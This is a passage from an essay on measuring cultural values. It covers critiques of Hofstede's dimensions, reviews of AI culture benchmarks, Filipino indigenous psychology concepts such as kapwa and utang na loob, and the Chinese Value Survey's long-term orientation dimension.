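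Hofstede therefore relied on checks against other data. Before publishing his book, he gave some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries at a business school in Lausanne. None of them worked for IBM, and they all answered in English, but the main differences between countries reappeared. This is strong evidence against the idea that translation produced the differences, but weaker evidence against a recruitment effect, since managers on an international course are also an unusual group.

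He then compared his country scores with national wealth, income inequality, spending on foreign aid and the results of other surveys, some based on representative national samples. The 1980 edition of his book listed about 90 statistically significant and independent correlations, and the 2001 edition listed more than 400. He complained that McSweeney had not mentioned them.

These correlations were central to Hofstede's idea of a dimension. He used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" for new students, and he told them that values and dimensions do not exist either, in the sense that tables do. He saw them as constructs, like forces in physics, which researchers should keep as long as they help to explain and predict behaviour. On this view, researchers should judge the Philippines' power distance score by whether it predicts anything, and it makes little sense to ask whether power distance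 is "really there" in the country.

Four hundred correlations are impressive, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how many other comparisons found no correlation. Many national statistics also correlate with wealth. Rich countries tend to be individualistic, give more aid and have better hospitals, so individualism will correlate with hospital quality even if it has no effect on it. Hofstede acknowledged that a hidden third factor could explain a correlation. By his own account, repetitions of the survey usually confirmed most of the dimensions, but not always the same ones.

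In *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, McSweeney (2010) tested a case that Hofstede had used in several publications to demonstrate the predictive power of his scores. McSweeney found that the scores neither explained nor predicted the outcome. One failed case does not invalidate hundreds of correlations, although Hofstede had chosen this case himself.

### Minkov's revision

The most damaging test of Hofstede's dimensions came from Michael Minkov, a sympathiser who had written with Hofstede. He reanalysed older data, then designed a new survey partly to see whether the dimensions would reappear. It covered a probability sample of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries, meaning that participants were selected by chance rather than convenience.

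Individualism versus collectivism held up well, though Minkov replaced Hofstede's country scores with new ones. Power distance looked like part of that dimension. The questions meant to measure uncertainty avoidance did not form a coherent measure. Masculinity versus femininity did worse, because the two sets of goals that should have opposed each other were positively correlated. Long-term orientation became useful only after Minkov redefined it. He also conceded a good part of McSweeney's case by concluding that differences between the branches of one multinational company are not necessarily a good guide to differences between cultures.

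By Hofstede's own standard, then, researchers should drop or rebuild several of the dimensions. Yet AI evaluators still use the old set. Fenech-Borg, for example, found GPT-4 individualistic and low in power distance, and ERNIE Bot collectivist and high in power distance. If power distance is part of individualism, the two results for each model are not separate findings.

### From country averages to individuals

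Nationality explains little of the variation in people's survey answers. McSweeney points out that it accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in Hofstede's own data. For individualism, an analysis of the English-language research put the figure at 1.2%.

Suppose that answers within each country have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 1. If nationality explains 4.2% of the variance, the standard deviation of the country averages is

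√(0.042 / 0.958) ≈ 0.21

If one country lies this far above the middle and another lies this far below it, their averages are 0.42 apart. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher country will outscore a randomly chosen person from the lower one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 1.2% of the variance, the figure falls to 56%.

The country averages can still be reliable. With 400 respondents per country, chance would typically shift an average by only 0.05, so researchers could rank many of the countries with some confidence. (Answers to single questions are also noisy, which exaggerates the differences between individuals.) Hofstede could be right about the ranking of countries, but a manager who used it to predict a new colleague's values would be wrong almost as often as right.

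Inferring facts about individuals from facts about their group is called the *ecological fallacy*. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that American states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53, although immigrants themselves were slightly more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of +0.12 among individuals. The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the native-born population could read. Schwartz makes a related point with the example of a hung jury, which cannot decide as a group because its members have each decided firmly and disagree.

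Hofstede himself warned against the fallacy, and he and Minkov called his dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals". According to McSweeney and the critics he draws on, Hofstede still slipped into describing individuals and organisations by their country's scores, and his readers did the same.

McSweeney adds that a questionnaire cannot show that national values cause behaviour, because it contains no observations of behaviour. People in Germany all drive on the right, and the law is enough to explain this. If most of the nurse's classmates have gone abroad, wages and visa rules might explain it better than Filipino values do.

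### Which objections reach Schwartz

Hofstede argued that McSweeney's criticism of survey data, if right, would undermine all survey research on culture, including Schwartz's. That is true of a general objection to drawing conclusions from averages of survey answers, but the narrower objections have different targets.

The ecological fallacy largely doesn't apply to Schwartz's theory of individual values, since he measures individuals and bases his circle on how one person's priorities go together. The theory also doesn't require nations to be cultures. Two Filipinos can score as differently as a Filipino and a Norwegian, which is consistent with Abu-Lughod's argument against treating cultures as homogeneous. The objection to nations does apply whenever Schwartz ranks countries. So does a version of the IBM problem, because he defends samples of teachers and students on grounds similar to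 Hofstede's. If students in Ghana are a more select group than students in Germany, comparing the two samples won't cancel out the ways students differ from other people in their country.

Thick description is the most serious challenge to Schwartz. He deliberately leaves the situation out of his questions, but for Geertz the situation makes an eyelid movement a wink. Schwartz can reply that a general priority still influences many particular choices. That is a factual claim, and neither a better sample nor a different unit of comparison would show whether it is true.

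### The critique in AI research

In 2025 several groups of researchers applied these arguments to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 prominent benchmarks in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* and sorted them by how they treated culture: as facts to know, preferences to share, behaviour that changes with the setting, or stereotypes to avoid. Most treated it as facts or preferences.

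The reviewers also found six recurring faults. The table shows how many entries they marked for each, with an example from an imaginary test about the nurse.

| Fault | Entries, of 21 | In a test about the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Material comes from a narrow, mostly Western online population | Nearly all | Reddit users decide what she owes her aunt |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 | Three students speak for every Filipino family |
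| A rating scale replaces moral reasoning | 7 | "It is wrong to leave relatives: agree or disagree?" |
| A country stands for a culture | 6 | One "Filipino" answer covers Manila and Mindanao |
| The majority answer counts as correct | 6 | Six of ten judges say "go", so "stay" scores zero |
| The question omits the situation | 4 | Nobody mentions that the aunt paid for the training |

The two most common faults concern sampling, and any survey statistician would object to them. The complaint closest to Geertz's, that the question leaves out the situation, applies to the fewest entries. This suggests that developers could fix many of the problems without giving up value dimensions. The counts are approximate. The table has 21 entries, although the reviewers refer to 20, and one entry, CoCo-LM, is a method for training models, not a test. In their text, the reviewers also criticise two tests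 for omitting context, but they leave both unmarked in the table.

Oh and colleagues go further and doubt that developers can keep culture in a separate set of tests. They describe current practice as a "trivia-centered paradigm", in which a model shows its cultural competence by naming dishes and festivals. They cite an analysis of MMLU, a widely used exam covering many academic subjects, as evidence that apparently neutral tests also depend on culture. The analysis found that 28% of the exam required culturally sensitive knowledge and that accounting for this could change the ranking of models. Their own example is an email to a superior in Korea, which often begins with a remark about the season or the weather. A grader looking for concise business English might mark the remark down as padding.

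They also show that a good answer is hard to define even for people who share a language. Annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech. Oh and colleagues want developers to design tests with the communities that will use the system, partly because outsiders do not know which tasks they have overlooked. Mainstream tests often ignore help with polishing English, for example, which matters to millions of people who did not grow up speaking it.

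Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, apply Geertz directly. They want models to produce "thick outputs", replies that reflect what something means to the people concerned. They argue that this requires adequate knowledge of a specific cultural context, the ability to express its nuances, and attention to the cues in the user's message. If the nurse had written that she was tired of hearing about *utang na loob*, a reply that explained it with subtlety might meet the first two conditions but fail the third.

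They conclude that cultural alignment exists only in individual interactions and is not a general property of a model, so a score of 90% on a general benchmark proves little. They recommend ethnographic evaluation, in which researchers study how people use a system in real settings, collect reactions from culturally diverse users and test revised answers repeatedly. They do not carry out such an evaluation. Their conclusion is also stronger than their argument supports. A doctor's tact likewise shows only in particular conversations, but after twenty of them a patient can reasonably predict how tactful the doctor will be in the next.

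### What a developer could test

Developers with only days to approve a model cannot commission anthropological fieldwork. Taken literally, some of the critics' arguments would rule out any test that developers could finish before release, and they would then decide based on commercial convenience. But the critics' advice does suggest a different kind of test.

The developer could write out the nurse's problem in full and then change one fact at a time. In one version the aunt paid for the training, and in another a bank did. In a third the aunt has already said "Bahala ka", and the nurse describes how she said it. People who know such families would judge which changes should affect the advice, and the developer would check whether the same changes affected the model's replies. This is close to the linguist's substitution test for phonemes. Some researchers have since built broadly similar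 datasets.

The developer would also report who the judges were. "Forty nurses in Metro Manila, answering in Tagalog" is a more accurate label than "Filipino culture". If 24 of them thought she should go and 16 thought she should stay, the developer could keep both figures and ask whether the model's reply would seem fair to both groups. A scoring rule that treats the majority view as correct hides this disagreement.

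Testing models on detailed local cases would be expensive. Fifty situations, with ten judges for each in 30 communities, require 15,000 judgments, and every new version of the model would need a new round. The results would also be hard to compare. A model might handle debts to aunts well in Manila and disputes over inheritance badly in Accra, and no common scale would show whether it was better overall than another model. Schwartz's questionnaire costs almost nothing to repeat. A developer might sensibly use it to detect that a new version had shifted towards conformity, and then use the detailed cases to find out how the shift affects the model's advice.

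Neither method specifies who should judge. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend designing scenarios with "cultural insiders", but somebody has to decide who counts as one. The aunt, the nurse and a cousin who left for Dublin ten years ago could all claim to be insiders, and they would probably rate the same reply differently.

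## The case for values defined within each culture

Virgilio Enriquez founded *Sikolohiyang Pilipino* ("Filipino psychology"), the Filipino movement in indigenous psychology. In *Filipino Psychology in the Third World* (1977), he endorsed a definition of a Filipino as anyone who sincerely feels, thinks and says they are one, which could include people living abroad. He objected to psychologists, many of them Filipino, who described Filipinos in categories from American textbooks.

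Enriquez had studied those textbooks himself. Gastardo-Conaco (2005) recounts in *The Development of a Filipino Indigenous Psychology* that he returned to the University of the Philippines in 1971 with a doctorate from Northwestern University, where the experimental psychologist Donald Campbell had supervised his dissertation on bilingualism. Students in Manila were protesting against President Ferdinand Marcos and his American backers and had barricaded the campus against the military, yet in their lectures they still learned American psychology in English. The new movement held its first conference in 1975, and a year later Enriquez founded an association that admitted historians, writers and artists as well as psychologists.

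### American readings of Filipino conduct

Frank Lynch, an American Jesuit anthropologist, gave an influential account of Filipino values, which Church and Katigbak (2002) summarise in *Indigenization of Psychology in the Philippines*. Lynch thought lowland Filipinos sought social acceptance and won it by keeping relations smooth. They did this by speaking in euphemisms, using go-betweens and practising *pakikisama*, or going along with others.

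Enriquez objected to treating one word from a large vocabulary for dealing with people as a national value, though he didn't deny that Filipinos go along with others. Filipinos also say *ayaw kong makisama*, "I don't want to go along". Someone who refuses a share in corruption may get a reputation for not knowing how to go along, and Enriquez asked, "What kind of value is that?"

He blamed the error partly on grammar. English speakers look for the meaning of a word in its root, but in Tagalog the prefix can matter more. For example, *usap* means "talk" and *pakiusap* means "request". A researcher who looks only at the root *sama* ("together") will not connect *pakikisama* with *pakikibaka* ("joining a struggle"), although both begin with the same prefix. "Shame" is a poor translation of *hiya* because the meaning of *hiya* varies with its affixes.

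The error also had political uses, because it implied that Filipinos, who supposedly prized gratitude and getting along, should be thankful for American aid and slow to protest. Enriquez answered with a story about Filipino stewards in the US Navy whose officers treated them as personal servants. The stewards would have seemed entirely deferential to an observer in the dining room, but they were secretly making the officers' coffee with socks they had worn for a week.

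Enriquez admitted that people of any nationality might have done the same. The story shows that smooth relations can conceal opposition that a study of polite behaviour alone would miss. It doesn't refute Lynch, since the stewards did keep relations smooth on the surface.

### Kapwa and its levels

Enriquez thought *kapwa* was a better starting point. Dictionaries translate it as "others" or "fellow human being", but "others" excludes the speaker. Pe-Pua (2015), in *Indigenous Psychology*, explains *kapwa* as an identity the self shares with other people. Filipinos distinguish between *ibang-tao* ("not one of us") and *hindi ibang-tao* ("one of us"), and both are *kapwa*. Filipinos also use the word in everyday moral talk. The Inquirer's *What it really means to be 'kapwa'* gives the example of someone who sees cruelty online and comments, in Tagalog, "Is that the right way to treat your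 *kapwa*?"

*Pakikipagkapwa* means treating people as *kapwa* (fellow beings with whom one shares an identity). A company president and a clerk have different jobs and incomes, but *pakikipagkapwa* requires each to treat the other as an equal in dignity. Enriquez considered it incompatible with exploitation, so when one side abuses the other, the fitting response is *pakikibaka* (struggle) rather than *pakikisama* (going along with others).

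His 1977 address listed seven levels of interaction, all of them forms of *pakikipagkapwa*. The last column gives an imagined example of each level with a new neighbour.

| Level | Meaning | With a new neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| *Pakikitungo* | Civility | Greeting her at the gate |
| *Pakikisalamuha* | Mixing | Chatting at the shop |
| *Pakikilahok* | Taking part | Joining the street clean-up she organises |
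| *Pakikibagay* | Fitting in | Keeping quiet while her baby sleeps |
| *Pakikisama* | Going along | Staying at her party although tired |
| *Pakikipagpalagayang-loob* | Mutual trust | Telling each other about money worries |
| *Pakikiisa* | Being one with | Treating her eviction as one's own trouble |

On this list, Lynch's central value is one form of contact among several, and two others are deeper. *Kapwa* also covers both benevolence towards close people and universalism, which are separate values in Schwartz's circle. If Enriquez was right, Filipinos have a single concept for both and vary the depth of the relationship. A questionnaire with separate items for the two values could not reveal that.

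### Utang na loob as a debt with interest

*Reassessing the Ethics of Utang na Loob* (Mabaquiao and Piamonte, 2024) summarises the first two detailed studies of *utang na loob*, both published in 1961. In one, the anthropologist Charles Kaut found that the debt begins with an unrequested gift. Accepting it commits the recipient to granting the giver's later requests, and refusing it can cause offence. The return has no fixed form. Kaut wrote that a bunch of bananas might bring back a pig, a job in the municipal police or a vote. But the giver may ask only for something they recognisably need and the recipient can spare.

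Hollnsteiner (1961), in *Reciprocity in the Lowland Philippines*, compared this debt with two other kinds of exchange. In one, the parties agree on terms, as when two farmers promise each other a day's ploughing. In the other, custom sets the terms without anyone stating them. In both, people can tell when they are even and the exchange is over. With *utang na loob* they can't, because nobody can measure the service or its return. Between equals, the debtor tries to repay with interest, which may leave the first giver feeling indebted in turn. A debtor of lower status repays only part, and so remains in debt. Someone who makes no effort to repay incurs shame.

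These findings would give the nurse specific questions to consider. If her aunt is her social superior, the nurse should expect to owe her something for life. By Kaut's rule, the aunt may ask for something she needs if the nurse can spare it. If the aunt needs money for medicine, a salary in Dublin might meet the obligation better than staying in Manila.

### Utang na loob as gratitude and solidarity

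Enriquez thought this analysis focused on the wrong part of *utang na loob*. *Loob*, the inner self, occurs in so many Tagalog expressions that a colleague's list of them filled three pages. *Lakas ng loob* is courage, *kusang loob* is acting of one's own free will, and *sama ng loob* is resentment. Someone who starts with *loob* would ask whether the aunt helped freely and whether either woman now resents the other. Enriquez translated *utang na loob* simply as gratitude. Church and Katigbak describe the wider dispute as being over whether it is a contract-like debt or a commitment to human solidarity.

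The choice between these readings affects which cases a researcher counts as *utang na loob*. Suppose a politician arranges a scholarship from public money and the student's family later votes for him out of obligation. Davao Today criticises such repayments, using the Visayan term *utang kabubut-on*. Hollnsteiner treated the debts that politicians cultivate before elections as *utang na loob*. But the philosopher Leonardo de Castro translates *utang na loob* as "debt of good will". He holds that the giver must act freely, out of kindness and without expecting a reward, and that the recipient must take on the obligation voluntarily. By his definition, the politician has created a "debt of ill will", which is not *utang na loob*.

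Two researchers could therefore study the same hundred votes, and one could conclude that *utang na loob* sustains political patronage while the other concludes that patrons exploit a false version of it. More data on the votes would not resolve the disagreement, because the researchers differ on what counts as *utang na loob*.

*Revisiting the Filipino Value Utang na Loob* found that participants connected *utang na loob* with stronger social ties, but also with emotional pressure when people misuse it. That fits badly with a definition that excludes every bad case. Mabaquiao and Piamonte add that if the obligation were purely self-imposed, nobody else would have grounds to say that the nurse owed anything, and there would be no reason for the shame that Hollnsteiner observed. They keep "debt of gratitude" as a neutral translation and judge each case separately. This is safer for researchers,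 because defining a value as good rules out any finding that it does harm.

### Asking around

The movement wanted its own methods as well as its own concepts. The first was *pakapa-kapa* ("groping"), in which researchers enter an unfamiliar setting without a theory and search for some order in what they find. Another was *pagtatanung-tanong* ("asking around"), unstructured questioning in which participants can ask questions too.

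Someone studying debts in the nurse's neighbourhood might visit her aunt several times, answer questions about their own family and let the training come up in conversation. They would then ask neighbours about it and compare the accounts. Enriquez observed that Filipino interviews often have an audience anyway, with somebody listening in the room and perhaps others at the window.

The levels of interaction apply to research too. Most of the movement's psychologists hold that a researcher should reach *pakikipagpalagayang-loob*, mutual trust, before relying on what people report. They also want participants to be equals who speak their own language and have some say in the questions. Students have also done many studies of single words, in which they ask people to define a concept, name related concepts, and describe its causes and effects.

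Critics have pointed out that much of this resembles the participant observation anthropologists already practised. Church and Katigbak also warn that group conversations reveal what a group thinks better than what each member thinks, and that researchers who write their notes afterwards will forget things or remember selectively. Researchers could test the claim that deeper relationships yield more accurate answers by asking similar households the same questions after one visit and after ten, then checking the answers against other records. In 2002 Church and Katigbak were still calling for systematic comparisons of this kind.

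### Indigenisation from without and from within

Enriquez distinguished two ways of making psychology local. *Indigenisation from without* adapts an imported theory or test, such as by translating its questions or replacing unfamiliar examples. Filipino educational psychologists were already modifying American test items in the 1920s. *Indigenisation from within* starts with a concept or practice already present in the culture. Researchers clarify its meaning, work out the theory it implies and only then compare it with ideas from elsewhere.

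Schwartz had local researchers add values to his survey, but he had already fixed his ten types, so this was indigenisation from without. Indigenisation from within would have meant starting with the local values and working out what types they formed.

Adaptation is easier, and Pe-Pua reports that it has been the more popular route in the Philippines, Taiwan and India. In *An Empirical Analysis of Research Trends in the Philippine Journal of Psychology*, Clemente (2011) reviewed 219 empirical articles from 1977 to 2008 and classified most of them as Sikolohiyang Pilipino. Their most common contribution was addressing social issues. Because he counted work by either route, a translated test could qualify without introducing a Filipino concept.

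### Face and favour in Taiwan

The Philippine example influenced Yang Kuo-shu, who launched a similar movement in Taiwan in the late 1970s. Yang proposed a standard he called *indigenous compatibility*, meaning how adequately a researcher's concepts, methods and results reflect a phenomenon as it occurs in its own setting. The standard is based on fit rather than origin, so an imported concept could meet it and a local one could fail.

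Yang's theory divides relationships into three classes with different rules. Family members act from responsibility. "Cooked" people, such as friends, neighbours and colleagues, exchange favours and consideration, or *renqing*. People deal with strangers, or "raw" people, by weighing likely gains and losses. A generosity score averaged across all three classes might not describe how people behave in any of them.

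His colleague Hwang Kwang-kuo modeled how such rules operate when somebody asks for help. For example, a woman in Taipei wants a hospital bed for her father, and a former classmate introduces her to an administrator. The administrator first considers the relationship, or *guanxi*. He would help a close relative because of the need, and would weigh a stranger's request by what he would have to give up. The woman is neither, so *renqing* applies. If he helps, she will owe a return (*bao*), perhaps years later. If he refuses, she and the classmate may both lose face (*mianzi*), since others know about the request. In Hwang's account, people manage face deliberately because obligations are public and last a long time.

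Face in Schwartz's circle concerns only a person's own public image, but in Hwang's model people can also give others face or make them lose it. The administrator might care little about his own image and still agree because he doesn't want to embarrass the classmate. He would score low on Schwartz's scale for face even though he acted on face in Hwang's sense.

Hwang explained these patterns by both Chinese symbols and the long history of powerful leaders monopolising valuable resources. If the second explanation is right, similar rules might develop wherever an official controls something scarce, whatever people there call them.

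### Who counts as local

Most of the movement's concepts come from Tagalog, the language of Manila and the surrounding provinces. Cervantes suggests in *Misconceptions about Indigenous psychology* that this is because Enriquez came from Bulacan and was working from his own native experience. Cervantes argues that nobody should impose these concepts on other regions, and wants scholars there to develop psychologies from their own experience.

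Some evidence suggests that the concepts change from one group to another. In *Utang na loob*, Baldo and Quirante (2011) held group discussions about the idea with Ilonggo Filipinos, who call it *utang na kabalaslan*, and judged the Ilonggo concept parallel but not equivalent to the *kapwa* version of *utang na loob*. The differences included repayment. This was an undergraduate project, so it can only suggest what a larger study might find. If the difference is real, a psychologist who assumed that the Manila concept applied in Iloilo would be using what Berry calls an imposed etic, even though everyone involved was Filipino.

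Regional psychologies would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because Iloilo also has rich and poor, old and young. Researchers need a rule for when to stop dividing groups. A sensible one would be to separate two groups only if they classify cases differently, for instance if one thinks a salary from Dublin can honour the debt and the other does not.

The movement also contrasts an English-speaking elite with the Filipino masses, and prefers to study the masses because it believes the West has influenced their psychology less. By that standard, the nurse might seem less authentic than her aunt because she trained for years in English. This is hard to reconcile with Enriquez's definition, by which they are equally Filipino.

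In New Zealand, "indigenous" psychology refers only to the psychology of the Māori, a minority who live alongside the descendants of their colonisers. Māori objected to earlier research "on" them and wanted research "with" them. In the Philippines, "indigenous" usually covers the whole population, so a national psychology developed in Manila could treat the country's smaller ethnic groups much as American psychology treated Filipinos.

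The vocabulary is not purely local either. The historian Vicente Rafael argues that Spanish missionaries shaped how Filipinos understand *loob* by using it to translate Christian ideas of soul, will and conscience. This influence would be a serious problem for anyone seeking an original Filipino mind, a search that Cervantes rejects. It matters less for an emic description, which concerns the distinctions people make now, wherever they came from.

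### Checking the findings

Enriquez's followers have not settled whether *kapwa* includes outsiders. Enriquez applied it to strangers as well as friends, but another Filipino scholar, Ramirez, associated it only with one's own group. The psychologist Madelene Sta. Maria attributes such uncertainty to a reliance on speculation and too little research on how people use the word. *Understanding Pakikipagkapwa Through Analytics* (2024) discusses a 2008 study that tried to test this by sorting Filipino values along two dimensions, from self to society and from outsider to "one of us". All the participants were university students, and the result still needs confirmation.

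Sta. Maria also accused Enriquez of searching the language for terms that contrasted with foreign descriptions and treating them as values. Enriquez set "confrontative" values such as courage and resistance against "accommodative" ones such as *hiya* and *utang na loob*, and Church and Katigbak suspect that politics influenced the selection as much as data did. Tan, another critic, thought that researchers had gone from asking "What is wrong with us?" to assuming that nothing could be wrong. Correcting a colonial stereotype is a good reason to look for neglected concepts, but not evidence that they matter most.

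Disagreement within the movement was rare while its founder lived. Gastardo-Conaco, who worked at the same university, writes that the founder's ideas were "almost dogma" and had little empirical support. Outsiders also found them hard to check because many studies appeared only in Filipino, and many of the more than 200 local tests developed by Filipino psychologists were never published.

Some of the movement's psychologists defend publishing in local languages because they want their own societies to benefit first. Their standards of evidence are stricter in principle than in practice. Clemente explains that researchers who find a meaningful word in the local language must still show that the concept accounts for behaviour. A movement that accepts this has no principled reason to exempt *kapwa* from a test that the concept might fail.

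### Concepts that other cultures recognise

*Utang na loob* may also be less distinctive than its Tagalog name suggests. Kaut thought similar practices existed elsewhere. Enriquez agreed that Americans recognise such debts, but thought they preferred to settle them at once. Similarly, Church and Katigbak report that three Filipino personality inventories overlapped considerably with the five-factor model, a widely used Western description of personality traits.

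Pe-Pua claims only that mainstream psychology had neglected the movement's concepts, not that they were unique, so finding similar concepts in other cultures would not refute the claim. A concept can exist in many places and still be easier to notice where people have a word for it. But if a general measure of gratitude were as good as a measure of *utang na loob* at predicting whom the nurse would help and how, the local concept would add little to the prediction.

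Enriquez wanted to settle such questions by a *cross-indigenous* method, in which psychologists in several cultures would first develop concepts in their own languages and only then compare them. He borrowed the reasoning from Campbell, his former supervisor, and Donald Fiske, who argued in a 1959 article for measuring the same quality by several methods, because a result that depends on one method may be a product of that method. Enriquez applied this to language and culture. If researchers find a pattern only when they begin with English concepts, those concepts may have produced it. The pattern is harder to dismiss if it also emerges from independent work in Tagalog, Japanese and Hindi.

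The Japanese concept of *amae* is the presumption that someone close will indulge an inappropriate request, as when a grown son expects his mother to get up at midnight and cook for him. Susumu Yamaguchi and Yukari Ariizumi defined the concept from Japanese usage and then investigated it in three cultural groups, which led them to suggest that it might apply beyond Japan. Pe-Pua thinks *kapwa*, Yang's classes of relationship and Hwang's model of face could likewise contribute to a shared theory of the social self, but in 2015 she left the comparison to future work.

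## The case for universals built from local categories

By the time Pe-Pua wrote, other psychologists had already made such comparisons, though with different concepts and mostly in personality research. They share Schwartz's aim of placing people from many cultures on common scales, but also Enriquez's complaint that psychologists tend to write such scales before finding out how the people concerned describe themselves. Their solution is the derived etic, which is built from what independent local studies have in common.

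Berry first illustrated the idea with research on intelligence and attitudes. Thirty years later, in *Culture + Behaviour + Comparison = Cross-Cultural Psychology* (2019), he outlined a five-step research programme. Researchers search existing ethnographies for suitable places, do fieldwork there, form hypotheses about how the setting shapes behaviour, measure that behaviour with tools that suit the place, and only then compare cultures. He calls the result "cultural first, then psychological, and then comparative". He adds that the hypotheses often come from findings in other cultures, so imported ideas can still enter at the third step.

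### The procedure and how it can fail

For values, the procedure comes down to four steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Step | What researchers do | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Study each culture in its own terms | Collect values from conversations, stories and disputes in the local language | New informants keep naming values that the list lacks, or insiders sort cases differently from the researchers |
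| Compare the results | Match categories by the cases they cover | People who know both cultures disagree about the matches, or a match rests on a dictionary translation |
| Keep the overlap as shared | Write questions for it and try them widely, including in cultures that supplied no categories | In some culture the answers don't hang together, or they relate differently to behaviour |
| Keep the remainder as local | Measure it alongside the shared categories | Researchers drop it because it fits no common scale, or it predicts nothing that the shared categories don't |

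Suppose that separate teams in Manila and Osaka each found that people feel a lasting debt to a particular person who helped them. Questions about this feeling could go on a shared scale. If only people in Manila thought that a debtor's children inherit the debt, that belief would stay in the description of Filipino values. A team in Oslo could then ask Norwegians the shared questions. If Norwegians treated them as questions about good manners, the category would cover Manila and Osaka but not Oslo.

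In symbols, if E_i is the set of categories that the study of culture *i* finds, the shared set S and the local remainder R_i are

S = E_1 ∩ E_2 ∩ … ∩ E_n

R_i = E_i \ S

Taken literally, this rule is far too strict. If 20 values really are universal, and each local study has an 80% chance of detecting any one of them, the expected number detected by all of ten independent studies is 20 × 0.8¹⁰, or about two. Researchers have to either accept values that appear in most of the studies or return to the places where a value seemed to be missing and look for it. But returning means looking for something they already have in mind, which the method was supposed to avoid.

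### The Chinese Value Survey

Michael Bond's survey of students, in which three of four dimensions matched Hofstede's, began as a check on an earlier finding. Bond had collected students' answers to the Rokeach Value Survey, an American questionnaire, in nine countries. He analysed them by country and found four dimensions, each of which correlated with one of Hofstede's. Hofstede recalls that he and Bond were pleased but wondered whether the results agreed because Western researchers had produced both.

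Bond therefore asked Chinese scholars to list the values they considered basic for Chinese people, and turned their lists into 40 items. Students in 22 countries rated how important each item was to them, and Bond later added a score for China, bringing the total to 23. His team, publishing in 1987 as the Chinese Culture Connection, ran a factor analysis on the country averages. They found three matches with Hofstede's dimensions, which they interpreted as evidence for two robust dimensions, collectivism and compassion.

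The remaining factor matched none of Hofstede's. Bond called it "Confucian work dynamism" because most of its items appear in Confucian teaching. Minkov and Hofstede (2012) list its loadings in *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*.

| Positive pole | Loading | Negative pole | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.76 | Personal steadiness and stability | −0.76 |
| Ordering relationships by status and observing this order | 0.64 | Protecting your "face" | −0.72 |
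| Thrift | 0.63 | Respect for tradition | −0.62 |
| Having a sense of shame | 0.61 | Reciprocation of greetings, favours and gifts | −0.58 |

The loadings for persistence and respect for tradition imply a correlation of 0.76 × −0.62, or −0.47, so countries where students' average rating of persistence was higher tended to have a lower average for respect for tradition. This opposition is between national averages. As with Hofstede's dimensions, it need not exist within any person, so a Chinese grandmother might teach all eight values without noticing any conflict.

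Country scores on the factor correlated 0.70 with economic growth from 1965 to 1984. Hofstede called the finding sensational because he knew of no earlier link between culture and growth. With only 22 countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.87. Much of the correlation probably depended on a few East Asian economies that were then growing very fast. These neighbours partly share a history, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated countries would. The factor analysis also had more items than countries, so strong loadings could easily arise by chance.

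The Chinese survey followed the procedure only partly. It included questions that Western researchers had not thought to ask, but only Chinese scholars supplied the categories, so the questionnaire was as foreign to a student in Nigeria as IBM's. Any derived etic lay in the overlap between the Chinese and Western surveys. Confucian work dynamism fell outside that overlap, so under the procedure it should have stayed a local category until researchers had tested it elsewhere. Hofstede instead added it to his universal model in 1991. According to Minkov and Hofstede, he considered its correlation with economic growth sufficient reason.

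### Long-term orientation and its critics

Hofstede renamed the dimension "long-term versus short-term orientation". East Asian countries tended to score high on it, continental European countries fell in the middle, and English-speaking, African and South Asian countries scored low.

In 2003 the management scholar Tony Fang drew on Chinese philosophy to criticize Hofstede's long-term orientation dimension. In yin-yang thinking, opposites contain and complete each other, so someone can look to the past and the future at once. Fang thought it made no sense to place some Confucian values at a "positive" pole and others at a "negative" one, as if people had to choose. He also argued that many of the 40 items in the Chinese Value Survey overlap in meaning. For example, a sense of shame and the protection of face are at opposite poles, although people often protect their face to avoid shame.

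Minkov and Hofstede replied that Fang had analysed the meanings of Chinese words without showing that the values correlate among Chinese people. They argued that even such a correlation would not matter, because the survey compared nations. On this defence, the dimension can still be used to rank countries, but it loses much of its Chinese content. If it makes no difference how Chinese people relate shame to face, the scale does not describe a Chinese way of thinking. The Chinese scholars would then have added new questions to a Western method without changing how anyone interpreted the answers.

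The more pressing doubt was whether the factor would appear in other data. Minkov and Hofstede found ten questions in the World Values Survey that resembled the Chinese items and analysed the averages of 38 countries. They had predicted one strong factor but found two, which explained 50.7% and 17.1% of the variance. Thrift (−0.82) and perseverance (−0.77) loaded negatively on the larger factor, while service to others (0.84), national pride (0.68) and religious faith (0.65) loaded positively. With its sign reversed, this factor correlated 0.81 with the original scores, but only 13 countries had both scores, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.47 to 0.94. The smaller factor concerned close families and resembled Hofstede's individualism.

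Their version also predicted economic growth after most of the data had been collected, which makes it less likely that growth had shaped the values. The correlation was 0.46 for 1998 to 2008, and 0.58 once they controlled for how rich each country was at the start.

The resemblance in content is weaker. Thrift and perseverance carried over unchanged, but none of the ten questions is about ordering relationships by status or having a sense of shame. National pride and the wish to make one's parents proud stood in for protecting face, though a person can be very proud of their country and care little about being embarrassed in front of colleagues. The most distinctively Confucian values on the original list had largely disappeared. In the new ranking, South Korea came first with 100, Kyrgyzstan scored 74, Albania 71, the Philippines 42 and Egypt 0.

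Minkov and Hofstede concluded that they had found "a universal dimension of national culture", and accepted that eastern European scores made the Confucian label inappropriate. They described naming dimensions as "a form of art, not exactly science". They also admitted that no theory fully explained why thrift and persistence should be opposed to tradition and helping others.

Better support for universality comes from a study that repeated Bond's procedure with items that Africans had proposed. Researchers gave the questionnaire to students in 14 countries and found a mirror image of long-term orientation, with African countries at one end and East Asian countries at the other. A third set of local categories had produced a similar contrast, which is closer to what a derived etic requires than finding matching questions in an existing survey.

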